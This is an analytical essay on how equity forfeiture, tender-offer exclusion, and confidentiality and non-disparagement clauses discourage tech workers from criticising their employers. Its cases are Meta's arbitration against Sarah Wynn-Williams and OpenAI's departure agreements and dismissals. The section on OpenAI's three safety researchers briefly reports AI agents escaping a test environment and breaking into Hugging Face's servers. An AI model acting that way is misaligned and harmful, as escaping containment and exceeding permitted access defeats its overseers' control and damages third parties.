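The sums have grown since then. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes OpenAI's share sale of October 2025, the largest on record for a private company. More than 600 current and former employees took part, and about 75 of them reached a new cap of $30 million each. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion in total, which leaves an average of roughly $8 million for everyone else. The sale came to more than a third of the $18.4 billion that employees of US start-ups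 sold in tender offers in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by Smalera. Anthropic held a tender offer in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, and employees reportedly sold less than buyers wanted because they preferred to keep their shares.

A company loses most of this power when it lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic has, because shareholders can sell without an invitation once any lock-up ends. OpenAI's employees will probably depend on company-run sales until OpenAI lists.

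### Forfeiture law in Delaware and California

Delaware courts have recently made it easier for companies to enforce forfeiture terms, at least against people who leave to compete. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024) concerned six partners who resigned and joined competitors. Their agreement spread part of their payout over four years and cancelled any unpaid amount if they competed. Their individual losses ranged from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million.

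Courts usually check whether a ban on competing is reasonable in length and scope. A lower court did so here and refused to enforce the forfeiture, largely because four years was too long. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that the agreement made not competing a condition of payment but did not stop anyone from working, and that the partners had chosen to compete knowing they would forfeit the money. Courts that follow this reasoning, called the employee choice doctrine, enforce the forfeiture without asking whether it is reasonable, as long as the employee left voluntarily. The Delaware court left room for exceptions in cases of bad faith, unconscionable terms or other extraordinary circumstances.

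It was unclear whether the ruling would apply to ordinary equity awards, because the partners were well-paid professionals and Delaware has a statute that gives partnership agreements special deference. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) held that it applied. Rutledge was a plant manager at LKQ, a car-parts company, on a salary of $109,000. He had agreed to forfeit his stock units, and any money he had made from selling the shares, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. When he did, LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Seitz saw no difference in principle between withholding a future payment and demanding the return of a past one.

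Seitz left open the possibility that a court might have to decide whether a repayment term is reasonable if it is so harsh that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. Seitz also found it unnecessary to answer a federal appeals court's question about whether it matters if the employee resigned or was dismissed. Someone dismissed for raising a concern can therefore still argue that the doctrine does not apply, because they did not choose to leave.

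Other states are less willing to enforce such terms. The Delaware Supreme Court listed California among the states that treat a forfeiture for competing much like a ban on competing. The outcome can therefore depend on which state's law governs the contract. Seitz recounts that federal courts found a separate non-compete agreement Rutledge had signed unreasonable under Illinois law and refused to enforce it, but Delaware law governed his stock agreements.

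California's wage laws may also protect vested stock. Employers there may not take back wages they have paid, and employees cannot sign that protection away. The California Supreme Court treated restricted stock as wages in Schachter's case, so an employee whose stock has vested has a good argument that the company can't reclaim it. But the court did not have to decide that point, because Schachter's stock was unvested. In Shah's case, the Court of Appeal gave the Supreme Court's remarks on restricted stock little weight and refused to extend them to options. An employee's rights may therefore depend on whether they hold stock or options. Neither court dealt with restricted stock units, which are common at large technology companies.

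### Forfeiture for criticism

The Delaware Supreme Court's rulings on competition do not settle whether a company can take equity from someone for criticising it. Cantor Fitzgerald's agreement also barred former partners from disparaging the firm to the media and set the same financial penalty for doing so as for competing, but the court ruled only on competition.

The closest case is *Seva Holdings v. Octo*, which Judge Wallace decided in Delaware's Court of Chancery in August 2024. According to Legal Dive, Arvinder Kakar had sold his company to an affiliate of Octo and taken a senior role there. They fell out and Kakar sued. Octo said that statements in his lawsuits were disparaging and moved to buy back his equity. Delaware law protects people from liability for what they say in court. Wallace accepted that this protection covers claims for breach of a non-disparagement clause, so Octo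 could not have won damages for the statements, but he held that it did not prevent the repurchase.

The law firm Morris James explains that the court did not think the repurchase would "chill" Kakar's lawsuits, because he could still pursue them if he gave up the equity. This is not very convincing, since having to give up valuable equity is an obvious reason not to sue. The ruling may not apply widely. Kakar was a founder who had sold a company, and a court might be more protective of an ordinary engineer who signed standard forms. It was also a trial court's pretrial decision, and most of the claims still had to go to trial, according to the law firm Sidley.

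There are good reasons to treat forfeiture for criticism differently from forfeiture for competition. An employee who joins a competitor gets a new salary and perhaps new equity, so they can realistically weigh one job against the other. Critics seldom get anything to make up for what they forfeit. The Delaware Supreme Court also stressed that a forfeiture for competing does not deprive the public of the employee's services. A forfeiture for criticism, however, may well deprive the public of a warning. The counterargument is that the employee accepted the equity on these terms and is still free to speak, knowing what they would forfeit. The Delaware Supreme Court has not yet chosen between these arguments for an ordinary employee, and statutes that protect particular disclosures could override the contract in any case.

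### How much each threat matters

Consider an employee with $2 million in vested equity and $3 million in unvested equity. The employee thinks that speaking out carries a 10% chance of cancellation of the vested part and a 30% chance of dismissal, which would forfeit the unvested part. The expected loss is:

(10% × $2 million) + (30% × $3 million) = $0.2 million + $0.9 million = $1.1 million.

If the company credibly promises never to touch vested equity, the expected loss falls by only $0.2 million, to $0.9 million. The balance changes with the employee's circumstances:

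| Situation | Chance of cancellation | Chance of dismissal | Expected loss of vested equity | Expected loss of unvested equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 30% | $0.2m | $0.9m | $1.1m |
| Company known to cancel equity | 50% | 30% | $1.0m | $0.9m | $1.9m |
| Dismissal very likely | 10% | 80% | $0.2m | $2.4m | $2.6m |
| Anonymous report | 2% | 5% | $0.04m | $0.15m | $0.19m |
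| Employee has already left | 10% | None | $0.2m | $0 | $0.2m |

The probabilities are illustrative, but a high chance of dismissal may be realistic, because most of the named whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues fared badly at work.

With these holdings, the threat to vested equity matters more than the threat to unvested equity only if the company is at least one and a half times as likely to cancel vested equity as to dismiss the employee. That is unlikely for most current employees, so a promise to leave vested equity alone would do little to reassure them. The same promise would protect former employees from the whole loss in this example, because they have already lost their unvested equity.

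The calculation treats a 10% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200,000, but someone with no other savings would probably fear the gamble more. It also leaves out what the employee could earn elsewhere. If a competitor would replace $2 million of the unvested equity, dismissal would cost the employee only $1 million of it, and the total expected loss would fall from $1.1 million to $0.5 million. AI companies compete hard for senior researchers, so some could realistically get such an offer, though it is less likely for someone whom employers now regard as a troublemaker.

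The cost of being excluded from a tender offer is harder to estimate, because the person keeps the shares. Exclusion will have made them richer if the share price doubles before they can sell, but they may end up with very little if it collapses. Exclusion does the most harm to people who need cash soon, for example to pay a lawyer.

### Whether wealth makes people freer to speak

Selling some equity can also make it easier for an employee to speak out. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to lose a job, hire a lawyer and wait six years for a judgment. On this view, OpenAI's October 2025 sale, which paid about 75 people $30 million each, left them with enough money after tax to speak freely about the company.

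There is surely some truth in this, but a company can sometimes reclaim the money after an employee sells shares. LKQ demanded the proceeds of shares that Rutledge had sold years earlier, and Delaware's highest court did not object in principle. An AI company's employees would need to check whether their award agreements contain a similar term. Many people also sell only part of their holdings. When tender offers recur, as they have at OpenAI and Anthropic, an employee who has sold $10 million of stock in one may still want to be invited to the next.

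Public resignations are a possible test of whether equity deters employees from speaking out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He left about ten weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. He would normally have lost any unvested equity by resigning, whether or not he spoke out, so his public warning could have put only his vested equity at further risk.

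Lau and colleagues do not say how much equity Coxon held or whether he had sold any, so his resignation is consistent with both theories. He may have been rich enough not to worry, or he may have risked a fortune. A proper test would compare the holdings of people who resigned in public with those of people who left quietly. Even then, the richest employees tend to be those who joined early, and they may speak out more because they know more about the company or because people listen to them, rather than because they are rich.

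## What confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses forbid and how companies enforce them

Employees who can afford to lose their equity may still have promised in writing not to speak. Breaking that promise can lead to anything from a warning to a damages claim larger than their savings. Meta, for example, has used a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a memoir about the company. OpenAI relied on its confidentiality rules when it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026.

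### The terms of a confidentiality clause

A typical confidentiality clause begins by defining confidential information, usually as anything non-public that the employee learns through the job, such as source code, research results, customer data and business plans. The employee promises to keep this information secret and, usually, to use it only for work.

How much a confidentiality clause forbids depends largely on how broadly it defines confidential information. Suppose an engineer knows that managers cut a safety test from three weeks to four days. No competitor could build anything with that fact, but most definitions would cover it because it is non-public and the engineer learned it at work.

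The confidentiality promise often lasts until the information becomes public, which may never happen if the information is embarrassing. Some contracts instead set a limit of a few years for ordinary information and no limit for trade secrets. Usually only the employee makes the promise, because the secrets belong to the company. In a settlement, the two sides may also agree to keep the terms secret, or even the fact that they settled, so the employee can't explain their silence.

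The usual exceptions are for information that has become public through no fault of the employee, court-ordered disclosures, and reports to government agencies. Exceptions for disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers are rare.

### The terms of a non-disparagement clause

Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, as Meta was then called, until it fired her in August 2017. She signed a severance agreement two weeks later. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), which opened her lawsuit against Meta, quotes the agreement's non-disparagement clause. She agreed not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company, its staff, products, management or finances, or about the circumstances of her employment and departure.

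The words "critical" and "detrimental" make this much broader than a ban on insults. Even a fair, mild remark that Facebook launched a product with too few moderators would count as critical. "Any person" includes a spouse and a prospective employer who asks why she left.

A narrow exception covers good-faith opinions that come up in the course of a later job or business, as long as they are not disparaging and do not rely on confidential information. A former employee who sells advertising for a rival could say that the rival's tools work better, but she could not use the exception to call Facebook's managers reckless, because that would be disparaging.

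In return, Meta agreed not to issue internal or public statements containing disparaging, critical or detrimental comments about her. This promise was narrower than hers, which covered any comment to anyone. It covered only statements that the company issued, so an executive could presumably still disparage her in private conversation. Meta arguably broke its promise in 2025, when a spokesperson accused her of making false accusations. It could reply that her book came first and released it from the promise.

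The clause has no end date, and Meta began enforcing it on 7 March 2025, seven and a half years after she signed. The clause doesn't make the agreement itself secret, but complaining about how Meta got her to sign would be risky, since that is a critical comment about her departure.

Another section barred her from recovering money on any claim a government agency brought on her behalf. A term like this lets an employee go to the agency but removes some of the reward for doing so. Rewards seem to matter, judging by the healthcare frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

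### Why public facts can still be off limits

When the memoir came out, a Meta spokesperson described it as partly a collection of "out-of-date and previously reported claims", according to the NZ Herald. Repeating claims that are already public can still breach a non-disparagement clause if they reflect badly on the company.

Suppose a former Facebook employee writes: "A United Nations report in 2018 spent twenty pages on Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar. The company should have hired Burmese speakers sooner." The first sentence describes a public document, and the second is an opinion any reader of it might form. Neither discloses a secret, but both would probably breach a non-disparagement clause like the one Wynn-Williams signed. If the writer added an unpublished figure for how many Burmese speakers the company employed, the post would also breach the confidentiality clause.

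A professor who had never worked at Facebook could write the same two sentences without risk. The clause therefore applies to the people best placed to say whether a published claim is true. Even confirming that a critical news story was accurate could count as a detrimental comment.

### The remedies, from mild to severe

The mildest response is a warning, which a company can issue easily and without having to prove anything. thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter post, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he got "an official HR warning" for sharing a memo with the company's own board about how well OpenAI protected its models and secrets against espionage. OpenAI later dismissed him.

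A company can dismiss only current employees, but where employment is at will, it can do so without proving a breach. Dismissal also often costs the employee more than any other remedy. Wynn-Williams says she lost 13,167 unvested restricted stock units when Facebook fired her, and values them at about $8 million in 2026. They were worth much less in 2017, but the 2026 value is about ten times the $780,000 that Meta says she accepted on leaving, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

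A company has to bring a claim to enforce these clauses against a former employee. Many contracts require arbitration, in which a private adjudicator decides the dispute instead of a court. Hearings are normally private, and courts can overturn the result only on narrow grounds. Arbitration keeps embarrassing evidence out of public files and is usually faster than going to court. Wynn-Williams's agreement sent disputes to the American Arbitration Association.

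An arbitrator may also order the person to stop speaking while the case continues. US courts very rarely do this. Judges presume that a prior restraint, which is an order that blocks speech before anyone has ruled the speech unlawful, violates the First Amendment right to free speech.

The most severe remedy is damages. A company normally has to prove how much a breach cost it. This is difficult when the breach is criticism, because the company can seldom trace a lost customer or a lower share price to one interview. A liquidated damages clause avoids this problem by fixing in advance the sum owed for each breach. Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach, according to Fortune (2026). Sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, more than her severance payment. Courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that punishes people instead of estimating a real loss, but a person has to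 risk owing the money to find out whether a court will.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Most of the detail about this case comes from Wynn-Williams, and Meta disputes her book and her lawsuit. She alleges that her supervisor sexually harassed her and that she saw serious misconduct by the company, including an offer to give the Chinese government access to user data. She says she stayed partly because she would have lost unvested equity that her family depended on. She also needed the health insurance after nearly dying in childbirth, and her immigration status depended on the job.

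When Facebook fired her, she lost her unvested shares and some of her bargaining power. She says she had to sign the severance agreement to keep her health cover and to claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on company business, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. She says about $311,000 of it remains unpaid. If this is right, the shares first gave her a reason to stay, and losing them then made the severance terms harder to refuse. But $780,000 is a lot of money, and a court may hold someone who accepted it to the agreement.

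She says the clause kept her from speaking publicly for years. She began to feel safer after Facebook announced in 2018 that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. In 2022 Meta told shareholders that it did not require "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct. She sent a 78-page report to the Securities and Exchange Commission in April 2024 and agreed that year to publish the memoir, *Careless People*. Relying on Meta's statements was risky because they concerned harassment claims and employment agreements, whereas she had signed a severance agreement and was writing about much more than harassment.

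Meta acted within days of Macmillan announcing the book in March 2025. Its lawyers first wrote to the publisher to warn about possible defamation, and did not mention Wynn-Williams's contract. A day later Meta filed for arbitration and asked for an emergency order. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing on 11 March, the day the book came out in the United States. She says Meta sent the notice to an old email address that it knew she didn't use.

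The next day, the arbitrator ordered her to stop making disparaging, critical or detrimental comments about Meta, whether or not she believed them to be true, except where the severance agreement allowed them. She also had to stop promoting the book. As far as it was in her control, she had to stop publishing it, stop repeating her earlier criticisms and retract them.

The order did not bind Macmillan, because the publisher had never signed the severance agreement. Macmillan kept selling the book, which reached the top of the New York Times bestseller list, according to Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Meta failed to suppress the book and may have helped sell it, but the order stopped Wynn-Williams from answering questions about her claims or defending them when Meta called them false.

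Meta says an arbitrator has already ruled that the book broke the agreement, according to Fortune. Wynn-Williams says the arbitrator's order contains no findings about the book's contents. Arbitrators often grant emergency orders because they think the claimant will probably win, which might explain why the two sides describe the order differently.

Meta also wants compensatory and punitive damages and disgorgement, which means handing over gains, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, Doctorow (2026) puts Meta's demand at $111 million. That would take 2,220 breaches at $50,000 each, though part of the total may come from the other claims. Doctorow is a fierce critic of Meta, so the figure warrants some caution.

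The order has also affected speech that has nothing to do with Meta. Wynn-Williams alleges that Meta monitors her public appearances and has asked the arbitrator to punish her for nearly all the recent ones, although she never mentioned the company or the book. She says Meta argues that she promotes the book whenever she draws attention to herself. After taking legal advice, she sat on stage in silence at the Hay literary festival in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. She says a second arbitrator, who is hearing the main case, has declined to lift or clarify the order.

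Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a California federal court in June 2026. She mainly argues that the order is a prior restraint, and that Meta should not be able to get from an arbitrator what no judge could give it. However, the First Amendment restrains the government, not private arbitrators. Wynn-Williams cites *Shelley v. Kraemer*, a 1948 case in which the US Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce private agreements to keep Black families from buying homes, because enforcement by a court is an act of the state. Judges have seldom extended this reasoning beyond race discrimination, so her argument is bold. Unlike most people who challenge a prior restraint, she also signed a promise of silence.

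Her second argument relies on a law that lets people who allege sexual harassment refuse to arbitrate if they signed the arbitration clause before the dispute arose. She signed hers after the alleged harassment but years before the conflict over the book. The outcome may depend on which one counts as the dispute, and on whether a case about a memoir "relates to" harassment merely because the memoir describes it. At a hearing in August, Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the $780,000, according to Law360.

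The order still applied in late November, when Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell lecture in London. She said she could not discuss her own case. Bot Mutiny reports that she called for protection for AI insiders and argued that the public relies on people "silenced by contract" to warn it about the industry's most dangerous product. She also asked the British government to extend its planned limits on NDAs to agreements people have already signed. Meta maintained that the book contains false claims and that her lawsuit is a ploy to sell more copies.

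In an essay published at about the same time, she described rehearsing sentences before she spoke and worrying about "which word will produce the next legal letter". *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her as saying she is scared of bankruptcy. She has an obvious interest in describing the order as oppressive, but her behaviour supports her account. She sat silently on a festival stage when she had a book to sell, and she had little to gain from that except perhaps publicity.

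It is harder to tell whether the case has silenced anyone else. Sarah Wynn-Williams's lawyer Debra Katz says that every current and former Meta employee who signed a forced arbitration agreement is watching. Her statement appears in Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), a press release from another firm representing Wynn-Williams, and is advocacy. Some employees may well have learned to keep quiet, but Wynn-Williams's book became a bestseller, which may have encouraged others to speak out.

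### OpenAI and the three safety researchers

OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is about information the company wanted to keep secret. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three about a month after METR published its report.

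OpenAI has given only a general account of why it dismissed three safety researchers. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which summarises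 other outlets' reports.

The researchers' accounts are more specific, and they differ from one person to the next:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.
- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
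- Balesni was working on agreements between AI companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the open letter by Korbak and colleagues, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

The public knows very little about what information they shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Korbak and colleagues deny that they were the source for an article in The Information about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor. They also mention rumours about a "board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

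In their carefully worded letter, they write that they do not "believe" they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, which leaves open whether they shared anything confidential. They also say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. If so, they might have followed a rule as they understood it and still broken it as OpenAI understood it.

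All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing down AI development, according to Bot Mutiny. This fits Balesni's suggestion that OpenAI punished them for speaking out. But Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing the frontier of AI development, so OpenAI could have punished hundreds of others for similar views, though these three also worked unusually closely with outsiders or on sensitive investigations. Without the details of the alleged breaches, we shouldn't be confident in either account.

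A confidentiality clause can also make it difficult for dismissed employees to defend themselves. The best way to show that a document was harmless might be to publish it, but that could be another breach. The company can keep its evidence private for the same reason, so outsiders may be unable to tell who is right, even if both sides are honest.

The uncertainty may also affect the researchers' former colleagues. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". That fear would be a reasonable reaction to unexplained dismissals, even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who don't know which act crossed the line can't avoid just that act, so they may stop talking to outsiders altogether, even when the company would not have objected. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work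 with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's memo agreed with their recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny. A clear written rule would also better protect the company's secrets.

The three researchers could still criticise OpenAI in public a week after it dismissed them. Wynn-Williams, who is bound by a non-disparagement clause, would risk $50,000 for similar criticism of Meta.

### The case for the clauses

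The best-known reason for confidentiality clauses is to protect trade secrets. A company may spend a year developing a training method that a departing researcher could explain to a competitor in an afternoon. Trade secret law gives some protection without a contract, but a company that relies on it must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the secret. Having employees sign a confidentiality agreement is a standard step.

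Security may be an even better reason for confidentiality at an AI company. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Details of the company's infrastructure could help a thief get to them. Even trustworthy outside experts may have computers that are easier to break into, so it makes sense to limit who receives such details. If Bloomberg's report is correct, OpenAI had a legitimate interest in controlling at least some of the information in dispute. But an employee's warning may itself be about security, as Aschenbrenner's memo was. A clause that stopped employees from reporting poor security to people who could fix it would make theft more likely.

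Confidentiality can also make internal debate more honest, because people are more willing to write that a plan is dangerous if they don't expect to see the memo in a newspaper. Wynn-Williams quotes an internal document on Facebook's plans for China, which warned that employees could become responsible for handing over user data in ways that led to "death, torture and incarceration". Staff might not have written that if they had expected it to leak, but the public had a strong interest in reading it. The need for candour is therefore a reason to protect ordinary internal discussion, but a much weaker reason to keep a grave warning secret once managers have ignored it.

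None of these reasons supports a non-disparagement clause. The best argument for one is that it can help to settle a dispute. An employee who has fallen out with a manager may want a payment and a promise that the company won't disparage them to future employers. The company may want the same promise in return, and may pay less or refuse to settle without it. A ban on these clauses could therefore leave some employees worse off. The argument is weaker for Wynn-Williams's agreement if, as she says, she had to sign it to keep her health insurance and recover her expenses.

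Companies also have a fair interest in stopping false accusations, which can do particular harm when they come from insiders, because the public tends to believe them. Defamation law already covers many of these accusations, but a lawsuit is slow, and the company must usually prove that the statement was false. Meta says that *Careless People* contains false claims, yet Wynn-Williams says it has never filed a defamation suit over the book. A company can enforce a non-disparagement clause without proving that anything was false. But a company that worries only about false statements could ask employees to promise not to make any, and leave them free to make true ones.

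## The OpenAI departure agreements of 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees choose between equity they had already earned and the freedom to criticise the company. Facebook had paid Wynn-Williams $780,000 when she promised not to criticise it, but OpenAI's departing employees made a similar promise just to keep what they already owned. OpenAI withdrew most of the arrangement by the end of June and is not known to have taken anyone's vested equity. It is hard to tell how much the threat had deterred former employees from speaking out by then.

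### How the documents worked together

Piper's second story, which North County Cruisers has reposted, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The arrangement rested mainly on these:

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Equity documents of the holding company for staff units, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Vested units vanish unless the leaver signs a general release within 60 days. OpenAI may cut the vested units of anyone it dismisses to zero, and decides who may sell in a tender offer. |
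| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, head of personnel | The leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. |
| General release and separation agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong non-disparagement, secrecy about the agreement itself, and liability for damages after a breach. |

The equity documents let OpenAI cancel vested units if a departing employee did not sign a general release. Such a release is normally just a promise not to sue over past events, so a new hire who noticed the condition would probably have expected a routine form. Most people first saw the release itself when the separation letter gave them a deadline to sign it, and its terms went far beyond a waiver of claims.

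Without the equity documents, a departing employee could have simply declined to sign the release. If the release had been an ordinary waiver, the threat to the equity would have protected OpenAI from lawsuits but not from criticism. The secrecy clause kept the arrangement going, because people who had signed could not warn colleagues who would face the same choice later. Piper's first story, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Simon Willison quotes another sentence from that story, which reported that people who signed and later violated the agreement could also lose all their vested equity.

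*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from about two weeks later, reproduces the main clauses. Departing employees promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This is somewhat narrower than Facebook's clause, which covered any critical comment. A researcher could argue that a sober paper on a model's weaknesses was meant to inform people rather than harm anyone. But one who lost that argument would have owed "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, so a blog post that reduced its value by a thousandth would in theory have cost the writer $80 million, although OpenAI would have had to prove the loss.

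Another clause forbade departing employees to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. The post interpreted this as a ban on almost anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include working on regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed one of the agreements, thought the clause only stopped people from stealing business relationships. The post conceded that he might be right. A departing employee without a lawyer would have had the same trouble interpreting the clause.

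Departing employees also had little time to find a lawyer, and most of them signed. The equity documents allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Piper reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week and was told that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity."

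After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his units and told him instead that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept his units but had no way to sell them, and the company could still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

Signing didn't remove this threat either. OpenAI had absolute discretion over who could take part in each tender offer, so it could exclude people from the next sale even if they had signed and kept every unit.

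A company can reasonably want a departing employee to sign a release, so that it knows the employee won't sue. It usually offers severance pay in exchange, which the employee can turn down without losing anything already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

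Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign the departure agreement. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he estimated on an internet forum that it would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that the prospect of media attention scared him a bit. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied, so the freedom for which he was prepared to give up $1.7 million was limited to stating opinions and discussing facts that were already public.

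Forum readers debated whether Kokotajlo was right to give up the money rather than sign. One asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than what he could have given to charity if he had signed. Another replied that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a leading AI company should probably not hold a leadership post in AI safety or policy, and that Kokotajlo might well hold one. Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

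Because Kokotajlo refused to sign, the secrecy clause did not bind him, and he could say openly that he had given up equity to avoid the agreement. He may not have planned this. Piper's first story mentioned his decision. Former employees supplied the documents for her second, so some people who had signed must also have taken a risk.

### The apology and the signatures

Altman responded on 18 May, the day after the first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so to people who refused to sign. He called the provision an embarrassment and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

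Four days later Piper published documents that cast doubt on this. Altman's signature appeared three times on the signature page of the equity documents, dated 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed the separation letter. When Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the equity documents without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

Altman's signature shows that he formally approved the power he said he knew nothing about. It does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted, and he may never have read the relevant pages. Kwon's position is more awkward because the letter he signed states the condition in one plain sentence. OpenAI staff were also emailing departing employees that spring to warn them about their equity, so at least some people at the company understood the arrangement well enough to use it.

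### The release of former staff

OpenAI made more specific promises on 22 May, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones unless the obligation was mutual. The next day, it told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", according to a CNBC report published by NBC Los Angeles (2024). This covered people such as Kokotajlo who had refused to sign.

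The exception for mutual agreements left some people bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Piper later wrote that the exceptions included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. If so, the exception covered few people, but they are people whose opinion of OpenAI the public would particularly like to hear. A mutual clause is easier to defend, though, because each side gives something up.

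The release emails themselves varied. Former employees who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quoted two versions:

- In one, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement".
- In the other, it wrote that it was releasing the person from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, but mentioned nothing else.

The first version is weaker in one respect, because it states only an intention, which can change. But it covers the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause, which the second version leaves in place. One person who had left when OpenAI was still only a non-profit got the second version and wanted to announce the release. The person then realised that an announcement would reveal the still-secret agreement, and said nothing until OpenAI's HR department gave permission.

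A former employee who had moved to the AI evaluator METR also pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. A cautious person could reasonably have wanted a signed release, even though OpenAI would have looked very bad suing someone after such an email and a court might well have held the company to its word.

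### The changes to share sales

The May promises left the second threat largely untouched, because OpenAI had not yet promised to let everyone sell. It dealt with this in June, in a document that it shared through its equity software. Newsio carries CNBC's account of what changed:

| | Before | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit per person | In at least two tender offers, $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff | The same for both |
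| Former staff at competitors | Excluded from official tender offers | Treated like other former staff |
| Forced repurchase at fair market value | Allowed at OpenAI's "sole and absolute discretion" | OpenAI would not enforce it and would revise the documents |
| More shares on offer than buyers want | | Current staff sell first |

Former employees had also typically had to wait months longer than current staff to sell.

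Even at market value, a forced repurchase could have cost the holder a great deal of later growth, because OpenAI would have chosen when to buy. The company was worth more than $80 billion in June 2024. In the summer of 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Someone bought out in 2024 would have missed most of this roughly tenfold rise in valuation, though new share issues will have made the gain on each unit smaller.

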